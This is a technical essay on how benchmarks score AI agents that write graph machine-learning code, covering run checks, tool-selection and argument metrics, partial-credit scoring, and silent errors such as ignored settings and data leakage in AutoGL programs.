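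Sorting failures by cause also helps, but only if the categories separate the agent's mistakes from the evaluator's. Trofimova and colleagues group outdated calls, functions that never existed and wrong package versions under "environment issues", although an invented function is clearly the agent's mistake and a wrong package version may not be. They give no counts for each category, so readers can't subtract the doubtful cases.

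### How often pipelines fail to run

Le and colleagues provide one of the clearer comparisons. Every system that needed a language model used Gemini-2.5-Flash, and each had five hours per task on one graphics card, with three runs per task. The table gives the share of runs that produced a submission and the share that produced a valid one:

| System | Submission made (%) | Valid submission (%) |
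|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Agent | 50 | 40 |
| MLE-STAR | 65 | 55 |
| MLZero | 70 | 60 |
| AutoGluon (no language model) | 80 | 80 |
| iML | 90 | 90 |

For three of the systems, 10% of runs produced an invalid submission. A harness that checked only whether a file existed would have counted those runs as successes. The ranking of the systems deserves some caution, because Le and colleagues built iML and had to restrict MLE-STAR's search to fit the time limit. On a second set of 16 competitions, which they also selected, the valid rates ranged from 31% for AutoML-Agent to 94% for iML.

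Trofimova and colleagues tested four combinations of model and agent software on 15 competitions, each in 14 languages, with three runs per setup, for a total of 2,520 runs. Each run had a three-hour limit. With AIDE, an agent that drafts and improves programs through a tree search, the pass rate was 61% for GPT-4.1-mini, 76% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 81% for GPT-OSS-120b. GPT-OSS-120b reached 76% with a simpler agent.

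Some of the other 19% to 39% of runs contained working machine-learning code. The grader imports the agent's functions and calls them itself, so a program can train a good model and still fail if it loads its own data, changes a function's arguments or puts code outside the required functions. Trofimova and colleagues list several failure categories of this kind.

The wording of the task also affects the pass rate. In a smaller test on ten competitions, every run of another model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, passed with short, structured instructions. With MLE-bench's longer descriptions, one run in three failed on five of the ten competitions. Differences between languages are harder to interpret. GPT-OSS-120b with AIDE passed 96% of runs in Italian and 67% in Ukrainian, but each figure comes from only 45 runs.

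All these rates are for models from 2025. Newer models very probably do better, but Hossen and colleagues obtained their full set of scores after repairs and don't report how many programs ran on the first attempt.

### The cost of real training, and cheaper checks

Training a small GCN on Cora takes seconds on an ordinary processor, so an evaluator can easily run all 200 GNN-AutoGL programs in full. Larger tasks can take much longer. Running the ML²B experiments one after another could take up to 7,560 hours, and Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* that a single MLE-bench run can take nine hours.

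One way to save time is to use fewer tasks. Le and colleagues used the 20 tasks in MLE-bench's "Lite" subset, which ranks systems in much the same order as the full benchmark. Another is to train for one epoch (a single pass over the training data) instead of 200. This still runs the loading, building, training and evaluation code, so it catches most crashes, but the test accuracy is a poor guide to how the finished model would perform. It also misses errors that appear late in training, such as a bug in the early-stopping code. An evaluator can also emulate training, so that the training call immediately returns an invented result. This checks the calls the program makes but not whether the model can learn.

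A third option is to run the code on a small sample of the data. *SEMPIPES* (Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter, 2026) lists first drafts that don't run among the common problems of agent-built pipelines. Its system uses a language model only to write individual data-processing steps. The system parses the code for each step, runs it on a sample and checks the form of the output, including its shape. This works well for tables, because any few hundred rows make a smaller table.

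Graphs are harder to sample. If an evaluator keeps the first 200 documents in Cora but leaves the list of citations unchanged, many edges will point to removed documents, and a correct program may crash. A sample may also lack one of Cora's seven classes, or fit in memory when the full graph would not.

Checking the code without running it uses the fewest resources but misses more errors. When Le and colleagues replaced iML's trial executions with a syntax check by a language model, the share of valid submissions fell from 90% to 80%.

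Zheng and colleagues tested a more ambitious substitute: having a language model predict which of two programs will perform better. They formed 18,438 pairs from 895 programs that agents had written for 26 tasks. For each pair, they gave the model the task, both programs and a written analysis of the data. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 58.8% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time.

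This is too inaccurate for scoring, but it can help an agent decide what to run first. An agent that used the predictions to discard weak candidates and then ran the rest reached its results six times faster than one that ran everything. The predictions also can't replace the run check. Zheng and colleagues drew their pairs from programs that had already run successfully, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can tell which programs will crash.

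## Checking API choices and hyper-parameters

A program that runs can still call the wrong functions, or call the right ones with the wrong values. An evaluator therefore has to check the hyper-parameters the agent passed as well as the functions it chose from a library's API (application programming interface), which is the set of functions the library offers to other programs.

GNN-AutoGL tests API choice only through the run check. If an agent calls a function AutoGL doesn't have, its code crashes and it scores zero, but an agent that calls a real but unsuitable function loses no points unless a checked field changes. The request names the library, yet Li and colleagues don't list it among the settings they check. If their script doesn't check the library, an agent that can't get AutoGL to work could train the same GCN directly in PyTorch Geometric and earn full marks. Many users would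 be happy with that, but the benchmark is meant to measure skill with AutoGL.

### Scoring the choice of tools

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GABench*, score the choice directly. Their benchmark has 10,400 tasks on 13 graph datasets, including Cora, and gives the agent 84 tools, which are ready-made functions for jobs like counting nodes or training a GNN. Each task comes with a reference sequence of tool calls and a reference answer. Tool selection accuracy (TSA) compares the agent's sequence of calls with the reference:

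$$\text{TSA} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\text{LCS}\left(S_{\text{agent}}^{(i)},\, S_{\text{true}}^{(i)}\right)\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|S_{\text{true}}^{(i)}\right|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, and $S_{\text{agent}}^{(i)}$ and $S_{\text{true}}^{(i)}$ are the agent's and reference sequences for task $i$. LCS stands for longest common subsequence, the longest list of items that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. The vertical bars mean length.

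Suppose the reference for one task is: load the edges, load the features, train a GCN, predict a label.

| Agent's calls | LCS length | TSA |
|---|---|---|
| Edges, features, train, predict | 4 | 1.00 |
| Features, edges, train, predict | 3 | 0.75 |
| Edges, features, predict | 3 | 0.75 |
| Edges, features, count nodes, train, train again, predict | 4 | 1.00 |

Loading the features before the edges does not change the result, but it lowers the score by a quarter, as much as never training the model. Extra calls do not lower the score. An agent that went through the whole list of 84 tools four times would score 1 on any four-step task, because its calls would contain every possible sequence of four. Arguments do not affect TSA either, so training on the wrong dataset does not lower it.

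The formula adds up steps over all tasks before dividing, so longer tasks count more. An agent that matches every step of a ten-step task and none of a two-step task scores 10/12, or 0.83, although it matched only one of the two tasks.

Tan and colleagues already assign each tool to a stage when they build a reference sequence. A tool that needs no other tool's output is in stage 1, and any other tool is one stage later than the latest tool it depends on. Tools in the same stage can't depend on each other, so a scorer could use the stages to accept harmless swaps.

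*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) treats order and extra calls the opposite way. It tests whether a model can write correct function calls given a request and descriptions of the available functions. When a request needs several independent calls, Meta's copy of the BFCL checker, which llama-stack's *feat* added to the company's Llama Stack software, matches them in any order but fails the whole answer if the number of calls is wrong. Requiring an exact count would be too strict for GABench, where an agent might sensibly look at a graph before training on it. Dividing the LCS length by the number of calls the agent made, and reporting this next to TSA, would expose an agent that called everything.

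### High tool selection accuracy, low success

GABench's graph-learning tools check that their inputs are valid and return a fixed accuracy without training a model, so the benchmark takes little compute to run and its results are stable. But a valid value may not be the one the user wanted. The tools accept a dropout of 0.5, for example, even if the user asked for 0.6. In Tan and colleagues' graph-learning example, the user asks whether two Cora documents are linked and states no settings. The agent reports a GCN with 64 hidden channels and 200 epochs, and neither number affects its score. GABench therefore measures tool choice but hardly tests hyper-parameters.

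Its results also show that tool choice can be a poor predictor of success. On node classification in graphs with numerical features, the language model GLM-5-turbo reached a TSA of 99.99% but succeeded on only 26.66% of tasks. Qwen3-235B succeeded on slightly more of the same tasks, 27.70%, with a TSA of just 25.76%. A task counted as a success if another language model judged the final reply consistent with the reference answer.

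These runs used the OpenClaw harness. With the same model in the Claude Code harness, success rose to 95.23%, and with Hermes it was 61.54%. Since GLM-5-turbo was already choosing almost exactly the reference tools under OpenClaw, its failures there must have had other causes, such as wrong arguments, misread tool outputs or a poor final reply. Long transcripts may have contributed, since the model read an average of 116,609 tokens on these tasks under OpenClaw and 10,668 under Claude Code. Tan and colleagues suggest that Claude Code suits multi-step work because it supports running code and tools repeatedly.

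The paper also concludes that current agents struggle with graph machine learning, but most of its evidence for this comes from OpenClaw. Across the five kinds of graph-learning task, GLM-5-turbo averaged 34.9% with OpenClaw and 87.8% with Claude Code.

### Three ways to read a setting

To check a hyper-parameter, the scorer first has to find its value. It can search the program's text, parse the program into a syntax tree, or run the program and inspect the model it builds. A syntax tree is a structured record of the code that shows the function and arguments in each call.

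Suppose a user asks for a 2-layer GCN on Cora with a hidden dimension of 128 and a dropout of 0.6, and the agent writes this:

```python
LAYERS = 2

def build(data, hidden=128, dropout=0.5):
    return GCN(data.num_features, hidden, LAYERS, 7, dropout=dropout)

data = load_graph('cora')
config = {'dropout': 0.6}
config['dropout'] = 0.3      # left over from an earlier example
model = build(data, **config)
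```

This example assumes that `GCN` is a library class that stores its settings, and that `load_graph` works. The number of layers comes from a variable and the hidden dimension from a default value. The program sets the dropout correctly and then overwrites it. The last line passes the contents of `config` to `build`, so the model has a dropout of 0.3, and four of the five fields are right.

The table compares three simple scorers. The text search accepts a field if the setting's usual name (`num_layers`, `hidden` or `dropout`) appears anywhere, followed by the right value. For the dataset and the model, it looks only for the name. The syntax-tree scorer reads the arguments of the calls to `load_graph` and `GCN`.

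| Field | True value | Text search finds | Syntax tree gives | Live model gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset: Cora | Cora | Cora | Cora | No record |
| Model: GCN | GCN | GCN | GCN | GCN |
| Layers: 2 | 2 | Nothing | `LAYERS` | 2 |
| Hidden dimension: 128 | 128 | 128 | `hidden` | 128 |
| Dropout: 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | `dropout` | 0.3 |
| Score | 4/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |

The text search gets the correct total because two mistakes cancel out. It misses the number of layers because the agent used a different name, and it accepts the dropout because 0.6 appears in the file. It would also accept a comment such as `# dropout=0.6 as requested`, or a value in a function the program never calls.

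The syntax-tree scorer ignores comments, but it gets variable names where it needs numbers. llama-stack's copy of the BFCL checker has the same limitation. It evaluates simple arithmetic, so `2*64` becomes 128, but it returns a variable's name instead of its value. This rarely matters in BFCL, where the model writes only a call with the values filled in. In a full program, the scorer would have to trace each variable back to its value. That is possible in this example, but not when the value comes from a file, a random draw or a hyper-parameter search.

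Inspecting the live model shows the correct value of every setting it stores. It can't confirm the dataset, because 1,433 inputs and seven outputs match Cora but don't prove that the data was Cora. The harness can wrap the library's loading function to log the dataset name in each call. It can record the learning rate in the same way, because that setting belongs to the optimiser, which adjusts the weights, rather than to the model.

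The harness also has to find the model, which an agent may have created inside a function and given any name. If the agent wrote its own GCN class, the settings may have unusual names too. The harness can still read the hidden dimension from the shape of the first weight matrix, which has 1,433 rows and 128 columns, but it can't read the dropout rate this way because dropout has no weights. AutoGL builds the network late, so the harness has to wait and may then find several candidate models. Even the right model can store a dropout rate that it never applies.

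Li and colleagues say only that a Python script does the checking. Their reference program puts the settings in a single dictionary with plain values, which a text search or a simple parser can read easily. GraphTeam probably copies this layout from the stored solutions, while ChatDev and the other systems may have arranged their code differently. If the script can read only one layout, some of GraphTeam's lead could come from using it.

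### When two values count as the same

Once the scorer has a value, it checks whether that value matches the requested one. Normalising both values first, which means converting them to a standard form, prevents differences in spelling or format from counting as errors.

Names are the simplest case. *ML-BENCH* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a failure in which the model wrote `citeseer` but the code accepted only `Citeseer`, the name of another citation dataset. A field check can ignore capitalization because both spellings mean the same dataset and the run check will catch the one the library rejects. Without a run check, a field check that ignores capitalization can pass a call that would crash.

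llama-stack's code goes further with text values. It converts them to lower case and removes spaces and several punctuation marks, so "April 1, 2024" matches "April 1 2024". This works well for dates but would be dangerous for hyper-parameters. The hyphen is among the characters it removes, so the text `1e-3` becomes `1e3`, and a learning rate of 0.001 would match one of 1,000. BFCL avoids this by comparing numbers as numbers. An evaluator who reused the routine on command-line settings, where every value arrives as text, would have to convert them first.

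A scorer must compare lists in order. Hidden dimensions of 128 and 256 describe a different network from 256 and 128, so sorting the values first would pass wrong answers. The container type usually matters less, and a scorer can treat the list `[128, 256]` and the tuple `(128, 256)` as equal. When a function expects a tuple, the BFCL code converts it to a list. Its developers note in a comment that this also passes some answers that wrongly supply a list.

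Numbers also have types. The BFCL code accepts a whole number where a function expects a decimal, but it rejects 128.0 where the function expects a whole number. The scorer should also allow a tiny difference for rounding, because if an agent computes a dropout of 0.1 as `1 - 0.9`, Python gives 0.09999999999999998. Text that looks like another type is harder to handle. Li and colleagues' own reference program sets `eps` to the text `'false'`, and Python treats any non-empty text as true in a condition. A scorer that converted it to the logical value false might misread what the program does.

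Recognizing synonyms requires knowledge of the libraries. An agent may build a GCN by using a class called `GCN`, stacking `GCNConv` layers, or writing its own class called `Net`. Some programs specify the share of values to keep instead of the share to drop, so `keep_prob=0.4` means a dropout of 0.6. BFCL gives each argument a hand-written list of permitted values, and *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) cites different date formats as an example. Such a list covers only the variants its writers thought of.

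A language model can recognise synonyms that nobody listed. *UniACE* (2026) prompts one with BFCL's rules, telling it to require exact function and argument names but to accept values of a different type if they mean the same thing. BFCL's own checker is a program, and *Notation Matters* (2026) calls BFCL the most reproducible of its four benchmarks because it avoids the cost and variance of a language-model judge.

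Sometimes an agent leaves out a setting because the library's default is already correct. A scorer that uses a text search or simple parser will find nothing and mark the field wrong, while one that inspects the instantiated model will find the right value. BFCL marks which arguments an LLM may leave out, but it also fails any call with an argument that isn't in the reference. That second rule would not work for GNN-AutoGL, because its programs need settings the request doesn't mention, such as a learning rate, and its scorer should ignore those.

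### Turning fields into a score

Partial credit is the $k/K$ rule that GNN-AutoGL uses. The all-correct rule gives 1 if the code runs with every field right, and 0 otherwise. A weighted score counts some fields more than others:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of field $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the field is right and 0 if it is wrong. The next table uses weights of 4 for the dataset, 3 for the model, 2 for the hidden dimension and 1 for dropout.

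| Wrong fields | $k/K$ | All-correct | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Dropout | 0.75 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Dataset | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Dataset and model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |

Precision and recall are useful when a program can set more values than the request specifies. Recall is the share of required values that the program includes, and precision is the share of the program's values that are right. The $k/K$ score and TSA are both forms of recall. Suppose a request specifies four values, including dropout, and an agent hedges by training one model with a dropout of 0.5 and another with 0.6. A scorer that accepts any match finds all four required values, so recall is 1, but one of the program's five values is wrong, so precision is 0.8. Precision should cover only the fields in the request, or it would penalise programs for choosing a learning rate when the request doesn't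 specify one.

#### How far the rules can differ

If an agent's programs always run and it gets each of five fields right 90% of the time, independently of the others, its average $k/K$ is 0.90. Its all-correct score is $0.9^5$, or 0.59, so about four programs in ten have at least one wrong setting. With ten fields, the all-correct score would fall to 0.35, while the average $k/K$ would stay at 0.90. To score 0.90 under the all-correct rule with five fields, the agent would have to get each field right about 98% of the time.

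Real errors often occur together. With five fields, an average $k/K$ of 0.90 is compatible with any all-correct score from 0.50 to 0.90. The all-correct score is 0.90 if one program in ten has every field wrong and the rest are perfect. It falls to 0.50 if no program has more than one wrong field, because half of the programs then contain an error. Neither score can therefore be calculated from the other without the results for each program.

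#### For and against partial credit

The best argument for partial credit is that it helps compare weak agents. When few programs are entirely right, almost every agent scores near zero under the all-correct rule, but $k/K$ still separates an agent that gets half the fields right from one that gets none. A program with only the dropout wrong is also of some use to a user who can correct that number.

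Partial credit makes scores more precise because each problem contributes more than a yes or no, but the benefit depends on how good the agents are. On 200 problems with five independent fields each, chance alone would typically move the 90% agent's score by about 1 point under $k/K$ and 3.5 points under the all-correct rule. But the all-correct rule also widens the gaps between agents. An agent that gets 95% of fields right would lead the 90% agent by 5 points under $k/K$ and by 18 points under the all-correct rule. These leads are almost equally clear relative to chance variation, at 4.3 and 4.0 standard errors. For agents that get 50% and 55% of fields right, the lead is 2.2 standard errors under $k/K$ and 1.0 under the all-correct rule. Partial credit is therefore much better than the all-correct rule at separating weak agents, but only slightly better at separating strong ones.

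The main objection to $k/K$ is that it treats all fields as equally important. Training on the wrong dataset loses an agent no more credit than using the wrong dropout. A user who wants to know how a GCN performs on Cora can learn something from a model with a dropout of 0.5, but nothing from a model trained on Citeseer. Weighting the fields reduces this problem, but someone has to choose the weights, and different choices can change the ranking of agents. It may be simpler to require the correct dataset and model before giving any credit, and then score the remaining fields with $k/K$.

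The all-correct rule, however, magnifies the checker's mistakes. If the checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct fields, a perfect agent loses 2 points under $k/K$ but nearly 10 under the all-correct rule with five fields. An evaluator who chooses the all-correct rule therefore needs much better normalisation.

A field can also earn partial credit. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of function calls in conversations, grades text values by how well they match the reference but marks all other values right or wrong. The same split makes sense for GNN settings, because an agent that only had to copy a dropout of 0.6 and wrote 0.59 has made a mistake, even though the two values are close.

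The all-correct rule comes closest to measuring whether the agent wrote a program that the user can use without changes. Partial credit is more useful for finding errors if the evaluator publishes the result for each field.

### ML-Bench: an all-correct benchmark

ML-Bench, which Tang and colleagues built a year before GNN-AutoGL, has 9,641 examples from 18 machine-learning code repositories on GitHub, including the graph library DGL. In each example, the model has to write code that runs something from a repository with particular arguments, such as a model name, learning rate and batch size. The code fails if it doesn't run or if any of the requested values is wrong.

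Eight computer science graduate students collected ML-Bench's tasks from the repositories' README files, picked out the important arguments and combined different values for them. ChatGPT then wrote differently worded requests containing those values. The requests therefore vary more than GNN-AutoGL's, which follow a single template, and their values often differ from those in the README. Before running a program, the harness checks its arguments against the documentation and the request. Tang and colleagues added this step because a model may have seen the repository during training and could repeat a memorised example instead of following the user's request.

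Of the 260 answers in the test set, 214 are short command-line scripts and 46 are Python code. A script normally states each setting next to its name, as in `--batch_size 16`, so a scorer can read settings more easily in a script than in Python code.

The benchmark has two versions. In ML-LLM-Bench, the model writes code for an environment that is ready to use. In ML-Agent-Bench, an agent starts in a nearly empty one and has to install packages and download data itself. The results are now history, but they show how demanding the rule was for the models of 2023 and 2024:

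| Test | System | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ML-LLM-Bench, one attempt, relevant README passage supplied | GPT-4o | 36.4 |
| The same, at least one success in five attempts | GPT-4o | 50.1 |
| ML-LLM-Bench | Graduate students | 86.8 |
| ML-Agent-Bench | AutoGen with GPT-4 | 8.8 |
| ML-Agent-Bench | SWE-Agent with GPT-4 | 42.6 |
| ML-Agent-Bench | OpenDevin with GPT-4 | 58.8 |
| ML-Agent-Bench | OpenDevin with GPT-4o | 76.5 |

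The agent tests used only a quarter of the test set. The three GPT-4 rows use the same version of the model, so the large differences between them come from the software around it, as in GABench. GPT-4o also did better in ML-Agent-Bench than in ML-LLM-Bench, although it had to set up its own environment. Being able to read error messages and try again probably helped it more than the extra work hurt it.

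Tang and colleagues sorted the failures into five types:

- Hallucination covers misunderstood requests and irrelevant or invented code.
- Lack of knowledge includes wrong argument names (`--lr` for `--learning-rate`), options that don't exist and the Citeseer spelling.
- Knowledge manipulation means failing to combine known pieces, for example joining a folder and a file name into a valid path.
- Syntax errors are faults in the code itself, such as undefined variables.
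- Operational errors occur only with agents, which may give up early or ask the user to do the work.

In one failure, the user wanted to train Cluster GAN, an image-generating network, with a learning rate of 0.0001, 100 epochs, a batch size of 16 and an image size of 128. The agent copied all four values correctly but sent them to `main.py`, which didn't exist. It then found the right file, `clustergan.py`, but the program stopped because some of the argument names were invalid. A scorer that only searched for the values would have given this agent full marks. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) reports whether the argument names are right separately from whether the whole call matches exactly.

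In another failure, the agent selected a version of the language model BERT that ignores capital letters but, in the same command, turned on the option to keep them. Checking each field separately could miss a conflict like this, especially if the request mentioned only one of the two settings.

### What function-calling benchmarks add

BFCL and similar benchmarks have tested argument values on far more models than GNN-AutoGL has. In one item that Inspect Evals' *BFCL* reproduces, a user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference answer is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The model has to turn "60%" into 0.6 and work out which number belongs to which argument. Argument values are easier to fill in from GNN-AutoGL's requests, because they give each value in the form the program needs, next to the name of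 its setting.

The checker can compare the call with the reference, as BFCL's syntax-tree tests do, or run the call and compare the results. These methods can give different verdicts. For example, a model could count the rolls that are not sixes and write `n=20, k=15, p=0.4`, which gives the same probability of about 0.0013. This answer would pass if the checker compared results, but fail if it compared calls, unless someone had listed it as an alternative. For GNN training, only comparing calls is much use, because there is no stable result to compare.

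BFCL's syntax-tree tests and *PluginEval* (2026) both use the all-correct rule. *PluginEval* counts a request as successful only if the model calls every required tool with correct arguments. It sorts errors into missed tools, wrong arguments and calls the model shouldn't have made, and divides the argument errors into missing values, wrong values and mistakes about time. This breakdown recovers much of the detail missing from an all-correct score, without giving credit for an unusable answer.

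*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) breaks down the errors of three fine-tuned models on 200 BFCL problems that need several calls. The models made the wrong number of calls on 5.5%, 10% and 36% of problems. Each model made the right number of calls but used a wrong function name or, more typically, a wrong value on another 7% to 10%. The models therefore differed mainly in whether they completed the list of calls, which an overall score would not show.

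Single function calls are now close to solved. Patil and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models did very well on them, but that memory and long tasks remained difficult. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the base model scored 95.5% on simple Python calls and 94.5% when it had to choose among several functions, before the training that the paper tests. BFCL has accordingly added harder tests. Its software page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists four versions, which progress from single calls to multi-turn conversations and then to web search and memory. jonathanding's *bfcl guide*, which takes its weights from the source code, reports that version 4 gives 10% to each of three groups of single-turn tests, 30% to multi-turn tests, and 40% to search and memory.

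This supports the expectation that a strong agent would copy GNN-AutoGL's few stated values almost perfectly. Once agents are that good, the checker's mistakes can make up a large part of the remaining failures. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) tested models on BFCL requests after rewording them naturally and adding related tools. They also found critical weaknesses in the evaluation methods. An evaluator could test GNN-AutoGL's checker in a similar way by writing one correct program in several styles, with variables, defaults and different argument names, and confirming that every version gets full marks.

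Models still make a different mistake on BFCL, calling a function when none of those available fits the request. In the failures that *Small agents should know what their tools do* examines after fine-tuning, the model picks the function closest in topic and makes up the arguments that the user didn't supply. GNN-AutoGL can't detect this mistake because every request can be fulfilled and states every value that the script checks. A request for a model that AutoGL doesn't offer, or one that leaves out the dataset, would test whether the agent reports the problem or invents something that runs.

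## Code that runs and is still wrong

The example request in GNN-AutoGL is for a 2-layer GCN with hidden dimensions of 128 and 256. An agent can copy these values correctly into AutoGL, get a program that runs, and end up with a 3-layer network. A setting's declared value is the one written in the code, and its effective value is the one the trained model uses. Simple field checks read declared values, so they don't detect the difference.

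### Two layers that become three

AutoGL's ready-made GCN is a class called `AutoGCN`, which takes its settings as a dictionary. Suppose an agent writes a dictionary with `num_layers` set to 2, `hidden` set to `[128, 256]` and `dropout` set to 0.6. In AutoGL's source code for the PyTorch Geometric backend, `AutoGCN` stores `num_layers` but never passes it to the network. The network builds one layer for each entry in `hidden` and one more for the classes. On Cora this gives:

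| Layer | Inputs per document | Outputs per document | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,433 | 128 | 183,552 |
| 2 | 128 | 256 | 33,024 |
| 3 | 256 | 7 | 1,799 |
| Total | | | 218,375 |

The parameters are the weights plus one bias per output, a trainable number that the layer adds to its result. A true 2-layer GCN with 128 hidden units has 184,455 parameters. The third layer also means that the network classifies each document from everything within three citations of it instead of two. The program prints no warning, and its test accuracy would probably look normal, since Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers.

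With the DGL backend, the same dictionary produces a program that crashes. AutoGL compares `num_layers` with the length of `hidden` and logs a warning that they don't match, but still builds two layers, one from 1,433 inputs to 128 outputs and one from 256 inputs to 7 outputs. The first layer's 128 outputs don't match the second layer's 256 inputs, so the program fails the first time data passes through the network. A scorer that reads the dictionary would give full marks on one backend and zero on the other, though neither program trains a 2-layer GCN.

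By convention, the `hidden` list in `AutoGCN` has one entry fewer than the number of layers, although only the DGL version checks this. The default is three layers with two hidden dimensions, and the hyper-parameter search cuts the list to the same rule. The request is therefore inconsistent, because it gives two hidden dimensions for two layers. A careful agent could keep two layers and drop one of the dimensions, or keep both dimensions and declare three layers. Either program would do what its dictionary states, but a scorer that compares the dictionary with the request would mark one field wrong. It would mark every field correct if an agent carelessly copied the request.

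This is how `AutoGCN` behaves, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark's reference program has the same fault. Li and colleagues pass the values as settings for an encoder, and AutoGL's *Deep Graph Library Backend* lists a separate encoder class for GCNs without explaining how it treats the number of layers. Frozenmad's code change *move auto module under hpo module, add property*, made in the lead-up to version 0.3.1, makes the node-classification trainer set the encoder's final dimension to the number of classes. The default final step is a `LogSoftmaxDecoder`, which, judging by its name, only turns seven outputs into log-probabilities. If version 0.4.0 works the same way, the encoder must produce the seven outputs, and a 2-layer encoder can use only one of the two hidden dimensions.

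### Other settings that go missing

`AutoGCN` can lose settings other than the layer count. The reference program for the example request also sets `eps`, which `AutoGCN` never reads. AutoGL's tutorial describes `eps` as a setting for the graph isomorphism network (GIN), a different type of GNN. The unused entry does no harm here, but it shows that the dictionary accepts entries the model doesn't use, including those with misspelled names.

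If an agent sets `drop_out` to 0.6 instead of `dropout`, the PyTorch Geometric version trains without dropout, while the DGL version stops and lists the missing setting. Both results assume that the agent's dictionary replaces the defaults instead of adding to them. A scorer that searches the text and allows for different spellings would find 0.6 and give credit for a setting that has no effect.

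The PyTorch Geometric version also silently clamps any dropout rate to the range from 0 to 1. If an agent writes the rate as a percentage, such as `60.0`, the code replaces it with the integer 1. Each layer ignores a rate that isn't a float, so the model gets no dropout. If the agent gives a list with one rate per layer, the code puts the last rate where the name of an activation function should go, then ignores it because it isn't a string.

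In the DGL version, the network stores the whole settings dictionary but never reads `add_self_loops`, which controls whether each document is linked to itself. Unless another part of AutoGL adds these links, the first layer does not directly use a document's own words when computing its representation. A scorer that inspects the live model would still find the correct value stored there. Counting the model's layers or testing its behaviour is safer than reading the stored dictionary.

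Automatic search causes a larger gap. If an agent leaves it on, AutoGL picks a dropout between 0.2 and 0.8 and sets each hidden dimension between 8 and 128, so it can't choose the 256 the user asked for.

### Silent errors at each step

A wrong effective value is one kind of silent error, which is a fault that makes the result wrong without stopping the program. Other kinds leave the dataset, model, hidden dimension and dropout all correct. The run check and the $k/K$ score miss every error in this table:

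| Step | Silent error | What would notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Load the data | The program keeps each Cora edge in one direction only | Counting the stored edges (5,278 instead of 10,556) |
| Split the data | The training set includes the validation documents | Testing whether the sets overlap |
| Build the graph for link prediction | The edges to predict are still in the graph | Comparing the test edges with the graph's edges |
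| Select a model | The program keeps the version with the best test accuracy | Changing the test labels and training again |
| Predict | Dropout is still on | Predicting twice and comparing the results |
| Measure accuracy | The average includes the training documents | Recomputing the accuracy from the predictions |

Graph libraries usually record a split as masks, lists of true and false values with one entry per node. A quick way to write a training mask is to include every node that isn't in the test set. On Cora's standard split, this trains the network on 1,708 labelled documents, including the 500 meant for validation, instead of 140. If training is set to stop when validation performance stops improving, it may run too long, because the network is also learning from the validation documents. The printed test accuracy still comes from unseen labels, but the user can't fairly compare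 it with Kipf and Welling's 81.5%.

#### Edges that give away the answer

In link prediction, the program hides some edges and the model has to predict which pairs of nodes they join. For this task, AutoGL's GCN computes a vector for each node and scores each pair by the dot product of its two vectors. A higher score means a more likely link.

Suppose documents A and B have no words in common and no other citations. Write their features as $a$ and $b$, each of length 1, so that $a \cdot b = 0$. If the program has removed the edge between them, one mixing step without weights leaves both lists as they were, and the score is 0. If the edge is still in the graph, each document has two links, including the one to itself, and both lists become $\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b$. The score is then

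$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b\right)\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b\right) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The model scores the pair of documents higher because the graph already contains the edge it is supposed to predict. Removing that edge in only one direction doesn't fully fix the problem, since one document still receives the other's features. This mistake is easy to make because libraries often store an undirected edge as two directed ones.

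#### Dropout, selection and the final metric

A PyTorch network has a training mode and an evaluation mode, and its dropout layers are active only in training mode. If the program never switches to evaluation mode, dropout stays on while the network classifies the test documents. The same fault can occur in a model that the agent writes itself if it uses PyTorch's dropout function, which, unlike the dropout layer, stays on unless the code passes it the network's current mode. In both cases the dropout rate is correct, so the field check does not detect the fault.

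Selecting a model by its test accuracy favors models that scored well by chance, so the reported accuracy tends to be too high. With 1,000 test documents and a true accuracy of 80%, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 1.3 points. Picking the best of ten equally good networks would inflate it by almost 2 points if their errors were independent. The actual inflation is smaller because all ten are tested on the same documents.

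A mistake in computing the final metric may change it only slightly. A network that classifies all 140 training documents correctly and 80% of the others has an accuracy of 81.0% over the whole graph, which would not look suspicious. A related mistake is to compare the test predictions with the validation labels. On the standard split this crashes, because there are 1,000 test predictions and only 500 validation labels. If the agent has drawn test and validation sets of equal size, the code runs and prints an accuracy close to guessing.

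#### What counts as leakage

Leaving test edges in the graph and selecting on test accuracy are both data leakage, which means using information in training or model selection that should be available only at test time. What counts as leakage depends on the task. Scaling the features of training and test examples together is a standard example, because the scaled training data then depends on the test data. In Kipf and Welling's version of the Cora task, however, the network may use the features and edges of every document, and only the test labels must be withheld, so joint scaling isn't leakage. It would be leakage if the user wanted a model for documents not yet written. GNN-AutoGL's template doesn't specify which kind of model the user wants.

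### How often silent errors occur

Nobody seems to have measured how often agents' GNN programs contain silent errors. The closest evidence comes from Hossen and colleagues, who examined 20 low-scoring results and traced 15 of them to mistakes in building the graph or handling its features. Studies of other machine-learning code give some idea of how common silent errors are, but they count different things.

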